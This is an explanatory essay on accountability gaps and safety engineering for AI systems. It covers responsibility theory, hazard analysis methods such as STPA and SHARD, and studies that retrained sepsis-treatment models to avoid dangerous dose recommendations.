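# Safety engineering and accountability for AI systems in medicine, transport and finance

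## What is an accountability gap, and what do safety engineers do?

An accountability gap arises when a system causes harm and nobody can fairly be held responsible for it, because its makers and users could not control or foresee its behaviour. Artificial intelligence (AI) has made the problem pressing, since many AI systems learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Safety engineers work out how a technical system could hurt people and then design it so that it seldom does. They first developed their methods for aircraft, nuclear reactors and cars, whose designers could usually explain how they worked.

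In an invented case, a hospital uses a program that recommends, every four hours, how much blood thinner a patient should receive. Its maker trained it on the records of tens of thousands of patients and tested it on records held back from training, where its doses compared well with those doctors had chosen. A regulator then cleared it. One night a woman arrives with failing kidneys and an unusual mix of other medicines, and the program recommends more blood thinner than her body can eliminate. The nurse checks that the dose falls within the permitted range, as the hospital's protocol requires, and starts the infusion. By morning the woman has had a brain bleed. The nurse and the doctor who wrote the protocol both did their jobs as instructed, and the maker's engineers can find no fault in the code. Who should answer for the injury?

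### Three gaps with the same roots

*Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019), published in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2020, divides the question into three gaps. Engineers, a lawyer, a philosopher and an author based at a hospital wrote the paper together, and each gap falls mainly within one of their fields.

The semantic gap is the difference between what designers intend a system to do and what they specify in writing. The makers of the dosing program wanted it to prevent clots without causing bleeds, but they could only specify something narrower, perhaps a score for doses that had moved similar patients' blood tests towards a target range. The responsibility gap is the difference between having helped to cause a harm and having had enough control and knowledge to deserve blame for it. The nurse, doctor and engineers all helped to cause the bleed. A liability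 gap exists when the victim bears the cost of a harm because the law requires no one else to pay.

The paper uses English law to show how a liability gap can arise. Under the rule of vicarious liability, an employer must pay for an employee's negligence at work even if the employer did nothing wrong. If a junior doctor had carelessly chosen the dose, the woman could have claimed against the hospital. But a program is not a legal person and cannot commit a civil wrong, so the hospital cannot be vicariously liable for it. She could try to show that the staff were negligent in trusting the program, but that claim fails if trusting it was reasonable, even where the same advice from a doctor would have counted as negligent. A claim against the manufacturer requires proof of a defect or of fault, and both are hard to prove for behaviour that nobody specified. Burton and colleagues think the gap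 is smaller for a system that gives advice than for one that acts alone, because a person at the bedside may still be at fault.

A law that made the hospital pay in every case would close the liability gap but leave the responsibility gap unchanged, because a hospital can be required to pay for harm without being to blame for it.

The paper traces all three gaps to the same causes: an environment that nobody can fully specify, a system too complex to predict, and the transfer of decisions from people to the system. One of its examples, the AI Clinician, is a real research system similar to the invented program. It advises on treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in intensive care. At each four-hour step, it uses 48 variables to assign the patient to one of 750 states, then recommends levels of intravenous fluid and vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure.

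The system's environment is hard to specify because doctors disagree about the right balance of fluid and drugs, and because treatments and bacteria change. Unlike a doctor, the system considers only the patient's present state, ignores the history, and has no data beyond the electronic record. That record misses some fluid losses, so the system may recommend more fluid for a patient who a clinician could see already has too much. The clinician formally makes the final decision, but a busy one may stop questioning the advice. Burton and colleagues describe a dilemma in which clinicians get less use from the system if they form their own opinion each time, but effectively let it make the decisions if they accept its output blindly.

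### Control, knowledge and Matthias's claim

On a view that goes back to Aristotle, a person deserves blame for an outcome only if they had control, in the sense that their action reflected what they intended, and knew what they were doing and what would probably follow. Philosophers call the knowledge requirement the epistemic condition. But people who take too little care to find out whether their actions will do harm are still open to blame, as Porter, Habli and colleagues (2018) note in *The Moral Responsibility Gap and the Increasing Autonomy of Systems*. This exception matters as much as the rule for engineers, because finding out whether harm will follow is a large part of their job.

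The claim that learning machines break both conditions comes from Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004). Matthias starts with ordinary machines, whose operating manuals list what they will do in normal use, which passes control from the maker to the operator. If a man burns his house down with a candle, he is responsible, because everyone knows how candles behave. If the candle explodes, the maker is responsible, because users don't expect candles to explode. For some accidents, nobody is responsible. If a technician steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, and it drops into a hole, the technician is not to blame and society bears the loss.

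Matthias argues that learning machines greatly enlarge this last class. In one example, an elevator system that adjusts itself to the traffic in an office tower one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, at considerable cost to the business. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will approach an optimum, but it could not have predicted or prevented this wait, because the system had changed its own parameters after installation.

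Matthias attributes the problem in the example to changes in programming. A programmer who writes instructions line by line can inspect and correct each one. A neural network replaces those instructions with a large matrix of numerical weights, and the programmer can learn what they encode only by feeding in test cases and watching the output. Reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error, reduces the programmer's control further if it continues while the system is in use, because the system then learns by making errors in use. The programmer changes from a coder into a "creator of software organisms". Matthias concludes that for a growing class of machine actions "nobody has enough control" to take responsibility, and that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge the gap. Society must either stop using such machines, which Matthias considers unrealistic,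 or face the gap.

Philosophers still dispute whether responsibility gaps exist, but Matthias's argument has limits even on its own terms. His elevator example depends on the machine changing after installation, and a dosing program whose maker fixes the weights before delivery does not change on the ward. Such a program is hard to interpret, which limits what its maker can know about it, but the maker can test the exact version that will treat patients. Matthias also allows, in a footnote, that a manufacturer who fails to advertise the dangers of a learning elevator might be responsible for selling it. In another footnote, he argues that a finding that 97% of elevators run close to their best performance is no guarantee against error, and so doesn't help decide who is responsible. Safety engineers would agree that the finding guarantees nothing but would still consider it useful for deciding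 responsibility, because their profession has always had to make decisions about machines without a guarantee against error.

### How safety engineers work

ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide by two international standards bodies for people who draft standards, defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. A safe product by this definition still carries some risk, and engineers use much of their vocabulary to describe how much risk remains and who accepted it.

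In course slides on the analysis method STPA, Thomas (2013) defines a hazard as a state of the system that will lead to a loss if the conditions around it are bad enough. On the ward, the hazard is an infusion that runs faster than the patient can clear the drug, and the harm is the resulting bleed. The distinction is useful to designers because they have considerable control over the pump but none over the patient's kidneys.

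Risk combines the severity of a harm with its probability. The probability depends in turn on how often people meet the hazard, how often something sets the harm off, and what chance there is of avoiding or limiting it. Some invented figures show how the parts fit together. Suppose the program recommends a dangerous dose once in 10,000 times, and nurses catch nine in ten of those. One recommendation in 100,000 then reaches a patient as a dangerous dose, and a hospital that uses 200 recommendations a day can expect such an event about every 500 days. (The sum assumes that nurses catch strange errors as readily as ordinary ones, which is doubtful with a program that is nearly always right.)

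If that rate is too high, the engineers reduce it, and ISO/IEC prescribe an order of priority. Designers should first change the design to remove or reduce the hazard, for instance by supplying the drug in a form too weak to do serious harm at any speed the pump can reach. Where they cannot reasonably do so, they add guards, such as a device that stops the pump at a set limit. Information for the user comes last and may not replace either. Design comes first because guards can fail and people do not always follow instructions. This ranking is hard to reconcile with Matthias's view that the manual transfers control to the operator, because to a safety engineer, a maker who relies on the manual when a better design was reasonably available has not finished the job.

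The risk that remains after all these measures is the residual risk. Someone has to judge whether it is tolerable, meaning that society would accept it in that setting, and the standard differs between settings. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a committee report from the US National Academies, says that settling it "requires a dialogue among engineers, corporations, regulators, and the public". An accident within the tolerable range therefore does not prove that anyone failed, but the decision to accept that level of risk can still be examined, and whoever made it should be able to explain it.

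The National Academies set out the usual order of work in eight steps. Applied to the dosing program, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Hazard analysis: the team lists the ways in which the system could lead to harm, with their causes.
2. Risk assessment: it estimates how likely and how serious each one is.
3. Mitigation: it chooses a measure against each risk.
4. Safety requirements: it writes the measures down as demands that the design must meet, such as a maximum dose for a given level of kidney function.
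5. Design and development: engineers build the system to those demands.
6. Verification and validation: they check the result.
7. Maintenance and monitoring: they watch the system in use for faults and decline.
8. Certification and documentation: they record the process and, where the law requires it, obtain approval.

Verification checks that a system meets its specification, while validation checks that the specification is the right one. A program that never exceeds the dose cap in its requirements passes verification, but only validation will show whether that cap is too high for people with failing kidneys.

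Porter and colleagues argue that, for conventional machines, this order of work has not only prevented accidents but also kept engineers in control of both what a system can do and how it does it. The team draws a boundary around the system, analyses its hazards, adds safety functions in proportion to the risk, and tests the result against the requirements. An authority can then approve one aircraft or car and trust that others of the same design will behave like it. Engineers still miss hazards, but so long as the system's behaviour is understandable in principle, it is reasonable to say that the person whose role was to understand it should have done so. Failing to do so is negligence, for which that person can be blamed.

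### What a learned component changes

A learned component, a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data, disrupts this order at the fourth step. No written specification states how to recognise a pedestrian or which patients will bleed. According to the National Academies, the specification of such a component is its set of training examples. Designers decide how many examples to collect and how varied they must be, and they set a target for accuracy by weighing the cost of more data against the cost of handling the component's errors elsewhere in the system.

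A specification made of examples is always incomplete, since nobody can collect an example of every possible input. Safety therefore depends on the component behaving sensibly on inputs the examples don't cover, and it may have learned something other than what its makers intended. The committee describes a system for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background, because nothing in its training examples showed that snow was irrelevant.

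Burton and colleagues call the result a "no free lunch" effect. Machine learning spares designers from writing out behaviour that they cannot put into words, which seems to close the semantic gap, but the difficulty returns when they must show that what the system learned matches what they wanted. In their example, a car's camera system gives an object an 83% probability of being a pedestrian. One frame later, with no difference that a human could see, it gives a 26% probability of being a person and 67% of being a road sign. An engineer can record that behaviour but would find it much harder to say which requirement it breaks or what to correct.

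Showing the match can also be hard for practical reasons. The best test of the AI Clinician would be to follow its advice for some patients, give others standard care, and compare the outcomes. But doctors may refuse to follow advice they think is unwise, and following it could injure someone. Its developers therefore used existing records to estimate how patients would have fared under the program's recommendations. For the comparison, they had to assume that each doctor's decision depended only on the patient's recorded state at that moment, and not on the patient's history or anything the doctor observed at the bedside. The evidence that the program matches good medicine therefore depends on a simplified model of medicine, and the test might not reveal a flaw in that model.

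Reliability targets for critical systems are also hard to meet with machine learning. A National Academies committee compared image classifiers, for which a 5% error rate on a standard benchmark counted as excellent, with critical subsystems, which must have a failure rate below one in a billion. The comparison is rough, because a single misread image seldom causes an accident by itself. But the committee judged that statistical learning alone could not achieve the required reliability, and that the rest of the system would have to make up the difference.

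Engineers cannot check some of the assumptions behind a learned component before release. They can measure how well it flags unfamiliar inputs, but only with unfamiliar inputs they have thought of, and they have to assume that future surprises will resemble those. Monitoring in use therefore matters more than it did for conventional machines. The National Academies want makers to detect new situations as they occur, collect data on them, retrain the component and test it again, so that the seventh step leads back to the fourth. For the hospital's program, that data would include the records of earlier patients with failing kidneys, which are also evidence of what its maker could have known before the woman arrived.

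## Can engineering make people more responsible for what an AI system does?

If records of earlier patients could have warned the dosing program's maker about failing kidneys, the maker cannot excuse itself by pleading ignorance. On this reasoning, safety engineering does more than prevent accidents: it also makes people answerable for some of the accidents that still happen. The argument has five steps:

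1. A person deserves blame for a harm only if they had enough control over it and knew, or should have known, that it might happen.
2. Hazard analysis and testing show the makers of a system how it could cause harm, which adds knowledge.
3. Limits on the system's behaviour, monitors that check its outputs and a way to shut it down add control.
4. If each of these tasks belongs to a named person or organisation, investigators can find out who failed to do theirs.
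5. Engineering therefore turns some harms that would have been nobody's fault into harms that are somebody's fault.

The conclusion covers only some harms, but it holds up fairly well for them. However, it depends on conditions that this short version leaves out, and the meaning of "responsible" changes between steps.

### Four meanings of "responsible"

*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) separates four meanings of responsibility, adapting a scheme by the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart. The first is causal responsibility, which an actor has for an outcome if their act or omission was a necessary element in a set of conditions sufficient to produce it. The nurse, the engineers and the program all meet this test. Causal responsibility does not imply blame. The paper criticises NHS England guidance that tells investigators of patient safety incidents to avoid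 the word "cause" because people link it with blame. It argues that investigators cannot explain how a harm came about if they cannot talk about causes.

Role responsibility is the tasks and duties that come with a position, such as a safety engineer's duty to look for hazards. It applies before anything has gone wrong. Legal responsibility means being liable to be punished or to pay compensation, and it applies afterwards.

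Moral responsibility also applies to past events, where Porter and colleagues distinguish between attributing an outcome to someone and blaming them for it. An outcome is attributable to a person who helped cause it with the required control and knowledge, and without undue pressure. It is then fair to ask that person for their reasons. Blame also requires that the person fell short of a duty or a standard of care that others could reasonably expect. A doctor who gives a risky drug for good reasons may have to explain a bad outcome without deserving blame for it. Software can cause harm and be given tasks, but on this view it has no moral duties and cannot be morally responsible.

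The engineering argument therefore starts from the duties people hold before an event and ends with blame after it. Having a duty isn't enough to make someone blameworthy; they must also have failed to carry it out. Porter and colleagues object to a UNESCO recommendation that responsibility for an AI system's decisions should always fall on people according to their roles. A system can behave unexpectedly, or meet an unexpected event, and cause harm even though everyone carried out their role properly.

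### Do the steps hold?

Blame requires less foresight than Matthias suggests. He argues that nobody could have predicted the particular wait that stranded the executive in the elevator, but people can be to blame for a harm without having been able to predict it exactly. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue that a manager who puts a car on public roads, knowing that nobody can adequately predict what it will do, can be culpable for that decision because the manager knew enough to see that it was dangerous. They are more hesitant about developers, who have less say in when a product goes on sale.

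A hazard analysis of a dosing program may reveal that patients with failing kidneys can receive too much blood thinner, even though it won't predict when a particular patient will arrive. That finding is enough to justify a lower maximum dose. Once a method of analysis is well established, a competent maker should know what it would have shown, so skipping it is a form of negligence.

This knowledge is less reliable if the system keeps learning in use. In 2018, Porter and colleagues pointed out that copies of such a system start out alike but become different as each learns from different data, so engineers who have examined the design may know little about an individual copy. After an accident, they may also be unable to tell a design error from a learning error. The dosing program has neither problem because its weights stay fixed.

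An engineer can cap the dose without understanding why the program recommends a particular amount. The engineer then controls the range of the program's behaviour, but not its choices within that range. But Burton and colleagues note that a self-driving car confined to certain stretches of highway, in good weather and with no overtaking, does less of what its makers wanted. A limit can even block a safer action. In 2018, Porter and colleagues gave the example of a personalised health program whose limits on exercise might rule out advice better for a patient than anything the designers foresaw.

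The person given control must also be able to use it. Porter and colleagues observe that it isn't feasible to expect someone to take over an autonomous vehicle safely in under ten seconds. If an operator has a stop button but too little time to press it, the button may do more to make them look at fault for a crash than to prevent one.

The fourth step depends on how well people define the duties. Porter and colleagues say a fair duty should be clear, meet a real need, be feasible for the person who holds it, and not conflict with that person's other duties. For example, an engineer whose delivery date leaves no time for safety work has conflicting duties, and someone else should have removed the conflict.

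Their example of a collision at sea shows how much such details matter. An operator on shore is controlling an uncrewed cargo ship and sees that it will hit another vessel. The communications link fails before the operator can change the ship's course. The ship switches to autonomous operation, but salt on its camera lenses and heavy rain prevent it from detecting the other vessel, and several of that vessel's crew die in the collision. The operator's failure to send a command helped to cause the deaths, but the operator could not have sent one without the link.

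Questions about people further from the scene are more promising. Investigators can ask whether the owner had the lenses inspected and cleaned, whether the camera's manufacturer allowed for salt water, and whether the communications company maintained the link. If each duty was clear, they can check whether the person or company responsible met it. If no contract assigned the job of cleaning the lenses, each company can truthfully say that it wasn't its responsibility. Even a breach doesn't settle who deserves the blame, because the maintenance crew may have been careless or their managers may have given them too little time.

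### Deciding the hard cases before release

Sometimes the makers of a system understand it well enough but have never decided what it ought to do. Burton and colleagues consider a car that finds an obstacle in its lane. A human driver might break traffic law by crossing the solid line in the middle of the road to get round it. A car that does not cross may surprise the drivers behind and cause a rear-end collision. If nobody has decided whether the car should cross, its behaviour does not reflect anyone's intention.

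Burton and colleagues propose that design teams settle such cases by reflective equilibrium, a method they take mainly from the philosopher John Rawls. Team members compare their judgements about particular cases with their general principles and other beliefs, and revise any of these until they fit together acceptably. The team should include people who understand both the technology and city driving and who stand to gain nothing from the answer. It could also include lawyers.

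In simulation, software searches for situations on the boundary of acceptable behaviour, such as those where harm is likely whatever the car does, and replays them with small changes. The team judges what the car should do in each. Its members might decide that the car may cross the line when the opposite lane is clear, but also believe that a car should never break traffic law. They would then have to give up one of these views or restrict the car to roads where the conflict won't arise. The results form a set of reference situations for the specification. For a sepsis program, a similar team might decide how much a patient's history should count, or at what point a busy clinician's reliance on the advice becomes unacceptable.

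The authors leave out the trolley problem, the thought experiment in which a driver must choose between killing five people and killing one. They argue that engineers design cars to avoid such dilemmas by driving cautiously, and that small details could change the right answer on a real road.

This proposal supports the engineering argument well, because a team that deliberately allows the car to cross the line has intended that behaviour and thought about its consequences. The team's agreement does not make the decision right, but if it was wrong, an identifiable group of people made it and can explain their reasons.

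Burton and colleagues acknowledge three limits to their method. The most serious is that it does not address responsibility for harms that result from events and interventions after the design phase, such as a change to the system once it is in service. This matters especially for learned components, whose makers depend heavily on what they discover after release. The method also needs firm management, or the team will still be debating after the technology has moved on. Finally, regulators should ideally oversee it, which would be a significant change for most of them.

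### Is there a gap to close?

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci would say that the argument so far addresses only one of four responsibility gaps, the one Matthias described, which they call the culpability gap. In a moral accountability gap, people cannot explain to one another why things happened, as when a doctor cannot tell a patient the reasons for an AI system's diagnosis. In a public accountability gap, citizens cannot get an explanation from a government agency, often because IT specialists and private contractors now make the real decisions. An active responsibility gap exists when the people who build or use a system do not recognise their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of a technology manager who sincerely believes that protecting users' privacy and well-being is not her job.

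Safety engineering helps most with the first of these gaps. It can also help with active responsibility, because hazard analysis makes it someone's job to look for harm. It helps less with explanation. For example, a monitor may block an overdose, but the patient still won't know why the program set that dose.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also warn against "solutionism", the belief that a new technique or law can fix the whole problem by itself. They propose meaningful human control instead, an idea that began in debates about autonomous weapons, and apply it to the whole combination of machines, people and organisations. Such control has two conditions. Tracking requires the combined system to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people. Tracing requires that, for each relevant action of the system, at least one person involved in its design, development or use understands what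 the system can and cannot do, recognises that others may rightly hold them responsible for its behaviour, and is able to live up to that role.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci illustrate tracking with the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while driving itself with a safety driver on board. Prosecutors charged the driver, who could have intervened. But the car's behaviour also depended on Uber's decision to test features on public roads before they were safe, and on the state's wish to attract technology companies. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think Uber and the state both bear some moral responsibility and owe the victim's relatives and the public an explanation.

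The tracing condition exposes a weakness in the engineering argument. A company might have engineers who understand a hazard, a manager who can stop the release and a safety officer whose duty is to protect the public. If the engineers never tell the other two, no single person may have enough knowledge, control and duty to deserve blame. Engineering therefore has to bring information to the people with the power and the duty to act on it. The tracing proposal gives little guidance on how to do this, and it leaves to future work how well the approach closes the gaps in practice.

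Other philosophers deny that technology creates a special responsibility gap. Tigard (2021), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, calls moral responsibility a "dynamic and flexible process" that can accommodate new technological entities. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, summarises part of Tigard's reasoning as two cases, neither of which leaves a gap. In the first, responsibility for a machine's action traces back to a human. In the second, it does not, and the machine is not a fit target for blame either, so the demand to hold somebody responsible was a mistake.

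An injured patient has reason to care which case hers falls into, and what engineers did beforehand can determine that. Tigard may be right that the second case involves no error in how we assign moral responsibility, but the engineering argument holds whether or not we call that case a gap.

Danaher accepts that responsibility gaps exist and thinks people should welcome some of them. Many moral choices are tragic, meaning that two obligations conflict and any decision involves doing some wrong. A doctor with time to save only one of two patients faces such a choice, as did the doctors who allocated ventilators early in the COVID-19 pandemic. People cope by persuading themselves that the choice was not tragic, by handing it to someone else, or by making it and living with the psychological burden. Each of these has drawbacks. Danaher argues that handing the choice to a machine can sometimes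 reduce them, but only if we do not then insist on holding a human responsible. He adds that some automated systems make tragic choices harder.

Few engineering failures are tragic in this sense. A safe dose existed for the woman with failing kidneys, and giving it did not require sacrificing another patient. When a choice is tragic, however, Danaher's view is in tension with the use of reflective equilibrium, because a design team that decides in advance who should get the last ventilator takes on the burden that he hopes a machine can relieve.

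People could also accept responsibility for harms that were not their fault. Nyholm and Lang, writing with a co-author about healthcare AI whose workings nobody can inspect, argue that gaps in responsibility are real and morally serious. They want those involved to share some moral responsibility voluntarily, without strictly being blameworthy, and they think using such systems in healthcare is permissible if they do. The dosing program's maker and the hospital could agree before its first use to investigate every serious bleed, explain the findings to the family and correct the program, whoever was at fault. But a voluntary promise binds only those who make it. Writing it into someone's role would make it more dependable, and whoever broke it would then be at fault in the ordinary way.

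### Fewer harms, but more of them blameless

Better engineering could reduce the number of harms AI systems cause, but a larger share of those harms could be nobody's fault. The philosophers Simpson and Müller, whose work Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, observe that bridges and buildings sometimes collapse although everyone took reasonable precautions. Society accepts that nobody is to blame for these collapses. If the makers of AI systems become equally careful, most of the remaining harms will be of this kind.

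An invented example shows where this objection is right. Suppose the dosing program causes 100 serious bleeds a year across all the hospitals that use it. Twenty result from carelessness. Nobody could reasonably have foreseen the other 80, because no method yet exists for finding the program's less obvious hazards. Safety engineers then develop a hazard analysis that can reveal the causes of 60 of those 80, so 80 bleeds are now avoidable, including the 20 from carelessness. A negligent maker ignores the analysis and goes on causing 100 bleeds. A diligent maker uses it, takes more care generally, and prevents all but eight of the avoidable bleeds. The other 20, whose causes no available method can reveal, still happen.

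| Situation | Bleeds a year | Somebody's fault | Nobody's fault | Share that is nobody's fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No method exists | 100 | 20 | 80 | 80% |
| Method exists, maker ignores it | 100 | 80 | 20 | 20% |
| Method exists, maker uses it well | 28 | 8 | 20 | 71% |

When the method becomes available and the maker ignores it, 60 previously blameless bleeds become somebody's fault, as the fifth step describes, although nothing has changed for the patients. Diligent use of the method then prevents most of the avoidable bleeds, which raises the blameless share from 20% to 71%. The objection is correct about the share, but nobody would choose the negligent maker in order to have more people to blame. The number of blameless bleeds is a better measure. It falls from 80 to 20 when the method becomes available and stays at 20 when the maker uses it.

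That number can still grow. If ten times as many hospitals adopt the program because of its good record, 200 people a year will suffer a bleed that is nobody's fault. If the program replaces doctors whose errors were often blameworthy, patients will suffer fewer injuries overall, but more of those injuries may be nobody's fault.

How failures are divided between the two columns also depends on who decides. Simpson and Müller would set the tolerated level of failure as low as is technologically feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that this invites engineers to decide, who may honestly believe they did all anyone could expect when a well-informed outsider would disagree. They note that courts have become less willing to let medical opinion alone determine what counts as malpractice. If outsiders concluded that the program's maker should have tested it on more patients with kidney disease,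 the maker would be at fault for some of the 20 bleeds now counted as blameless.

For the rest, the responsibility gap remains, though whoever accepted the residual risk should still be able to explain that decision. Porter and colleagues describe a view that attributes even unforeseen behaviour to those who voluntarily took the risk of deploying a system. Whether they also deserve blame depends on whether they showed the people exposed to that risk the consideration those people could reasonably expect. They would owe each of the 20 patients an account of which hazards they looked for, what they found, and why they thought the remaining risk acceptable. They can give that account only if they searched for hazards systematically and recorded the search.

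## How do engineers find the ways an AI system could cause harm?

In the oldest systematic methods for finding hazards, engineers consider what could break. In failure mode and effects analysis, a team lists every component of a system, asks how each could fail, and works out what would follow. For an infusion pump, the list might include a motor that jams, a sensor that reads low and a battery that runs flat. To build a fault tree, the team starts with one unwanted event, such as an overdose, and works back to the combinations of failures that could produce it. Suppose an overdose requires the pump to run fast and its alarm to fail. If the pump runs fast once in 1,000 infusions and the alarm fails independently once in 100, the team can expect one overdose from this cause in every 100,000 infusions. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, trace such methods to military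 technology from the 1940s and to the Apollo missions.

Neither method would have helped the woman with failing kidneys in the invented case, because every part worked as designed. The harm came from how the parts combined. The program gave too little weight to her kidney failure, and the permitted dose range didn't account for it either. A team could add "recommends the wrong dose" to its list of failures, but it would have no specification of which doses are wrong.

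In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe (2022) takes a general lesson from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson: "High reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety." A reliable part can contribute to an accident by meeting its specification in a situation nobody considered, and an unreliable part may do no harm if the rest of the system allows for its errors. Learned components make the older methods even less useful. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) observe that those methods work best when engineers can trace a problem to a broken part, and when the system follows explicit programming and doesn't adapt.

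### STPA, worked through on the AI Clinician

In the early 2000s Leveson proposed treating safety as a control problem. In her view, an accident happens when nobody keeps a system within safe limits, whether or not anything has broken. She and John Thomas later built System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) on that idea. Analysts go through its steps in order and return to them as the design changes.

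The AI Clinician, the sepsis adviser described earlier, is a good example because its design is small. Every four hours it recommends one of five levels of intravenous fluid and one of five levels of vasopressor, the blood-pressure drug, which gives 25 possible combinations for each of its 750 patient states. According to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, its developers trained it on the records of 17,083 intensive care patients in Boston. The training rewarded survival 90 days after admission to intensive care. A simplified analysis might look like this.

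The team begins with losses, the outcomes that people with a stake in the system want to avoid. Death and organ damage come first. STPA also covers losses other than physical injury, so the team could add that a family never learns why a patient received a drug. Next it names the hazards that could lead to those losses:

- H1: the patient's blood pressure stays dangerously low without treatment.
- H2: the patient receives more vasopressor than their condition calls for.
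- H3: the patient receives more fluid than their body can cope with.
- H4: the vasopressor dose changes faster than the patient can tolerate.

Sepsis itself is not on the list, because the designers of an advisory program have no control over whether a patient has it.

The team then draws the control structure, a diagram of who or what directs what. Hospital managers set the protocol, the doctor orders doses, the nurse sets the pumps, and the pumps act on the patient. The AI Clinician sends recommendations to the doctor, and its developers control it through the training data and the reward. Feedback travels back up the structure as monitor readings and test results, which enter the electronic record. The AI Clinician receives only this record, while the nurse and doctor can also look at the patient.

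Dobbe argues that any controller needs a goal, a way to affect the process, a way to observe it, and a model of how it behaves. The AI Clinician has a narrow goal and can affect treatment only if a doctor follows its recommendations. It is weaker on observation and on its model of the process. What staff see at the bedside reaches the program only if someone types it into a field that the program reads, and results from the ward reach the developers only if someone has the job of sending them.

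With the diagram complete, the team takes each command in turn and asks when it would be unsafe. A recommendation of no vasopressor is right for a patient with normal blood pressure and dangerous for one whose pressure is collapsing, so analysts always record the context with the command. They consider four types of unsafe control action:

| Type | Example for the AI Clinician's vasopressor advice | Hazard |
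|---|---|---|
| Missing when needed | It recommends no vasopressor although fluids have failed to correct very low blood pressure | H1 |
| Given when unsafe | It recommends the highest level for a patient whose blood pressure is already high | H2 |
| Wrong timing or order | It recommends a high dose from readings several hours old, after the pressure has recovered | H2 |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | It recommends going from the highest level to none in one step while the patient still depends on the drug | H1, H4 |

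The last step before writing requirements is to work out loss scenarios, which explain how an unsafe action could arise and reach the patient. In the case of the sudden stop in the bottom row, the program may never have learned to avoid abrupt changes, because its reward counts survival and does not penalize them. Burton and colleagues point out that doctors tend to leave a dose roughly where it was, but that the AI Clinician has no such tendency unless somebody programs it in. A small change in a blood test could move the patient into a neighbouring state with a very different recommendation. The doctor might then accept the advice without checking what dose is running. In other scenarios, the program gives good advice and the nurse misreads it.

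The team uses these scenarios to write safety constraints. The broadest is the reverse of the hazard, that the vasopressor dose must not change faster than the patient can tolerate. Three more specific constraints address the causes. The program must take the current dose into account, the screen must show the current dose beside the recommended one, and the doctor must separately confirm any recommendation that would change the dose by more than a set amount. Of these three, only the first involves the learned component. The team would have missed the other two, which may be cheaper and easier to check, if it had analysed only the model.

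### A hazard analysis that changed a model

In *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2021), Jia, Lawton and colleagues from York and Bradford did comparable work on a real model and retrained it as a result. The model is a close relative of the AI Clinician and uses a neural network to choose among the same 25 combinations of doses. The team used a method called SHARD instead of STPA. Two safety engineers, an intensive care consultant and two machine learning engineers went through each step of a clinical workflow and applied a set of guide words: omission, commission (doing something unintended), early, late and incorrect. They set "early" aside because doctors still disagree about whether giving vasopressors sooner helps.

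In the exercise, the team identified six hazards for vasopressors and examined one closely, a sudden change between consecutive doses. The body clears half a dose of norepinephrine, a common vasopressor, within seconds or minutes, so a change in the infusion acts fast. A sharp drop can cause blood pressure to collapse, and a sharp rise can disturb the heart's rhythm. The team found 19 possible causes, including a kink in the drug line, test results from the wrong patient, a doctor who accepts the program's advice too readily, and a reward function too coarse.

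The team then wrote a requirement that sudden changes in the recommended dose should be "close to clinician practice", with five more detailed requirements under it. On paper, the original model met all five. But when the team tested it on the records of 2,160 patients, it recommended at least one very large jump in dose for more than a third of them. The team defined such a jump as a change of more than 0.75 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute, roughly the difference between no drug and the highest level.

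The team changed two things before retraining. They gave the model a new input, the change in dose relative to the previous step, because a system that considers only the present state cannot tell a large change from a small one. They also added a penalty to the quantity that training tries to minimise:

λ₂ × max(|V| − 0.75, 0)

Here V is the recommended dose minus the previous one, and λ₂ is the penalty's weight. The penalty is zero for any change up to 0.75 and grows with the excess.

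| Who chose the doses | Patients with a jump above 0.75 | Share of 2,160 |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 60 | 3% |
| Original model | 756 | 35% |
| Retrained model | 170 | 8% |

The penalty cut the number of affected patients by about 78%. This is good evidence that hazard analysis can expose a fault that ordinary accuracy measures miss, and that developers can act on what it reveals. It is weaker evidence that the hazard is under control, because the retrained model still recommends a large jump for nearly three times as many patients as clinicians did. Jia and colleagues consider the requirement met only because it doesn't define "close" numerically. The penalty discourages large jumps during training, but preventing them in use requires a separate limit on the model's output.

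The threshold also misses at least one large change in dose. The model represents each dose level by its median, which is 0.04 for the lowest level above zero and 0.786 for the highest. A jump between these two levels is 0.746, just small enough to escape the penalty, although it would be about as hard on the patient as the jump from zero. The semantic gap can therefore reappear in the safety constraint. But critics can find this flaw only because the team published the constraint, and a number in a formula is far easier to correct than a behavior learned by a neural network.

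### What later studies found

In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) used expert opinion and earlier research to define four dangerous decisions the AI Clinician could make: leaving very low blood pressure almost untreated, giving the maximum vasopressor dose when blood pressure is high, withholding fluid from a patient who probably lacks it, and giving the maximum fluid to one who probably has too much. They retrained the system with a 30-point penalty for each such decision, chosen by trial and error.

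Clinicians made one of the four dangerous decisions at 21,489 (2.2%) of the 984,269 decision points in the records. The original AI Clinician would have done so at 20,079 and the retrained version at 18,929 (1.9%). Retraining removed about one in 17 of the original system's dangerous decisions, a far smaller improvement than Jia and colleagues achieved with abrupt changes.

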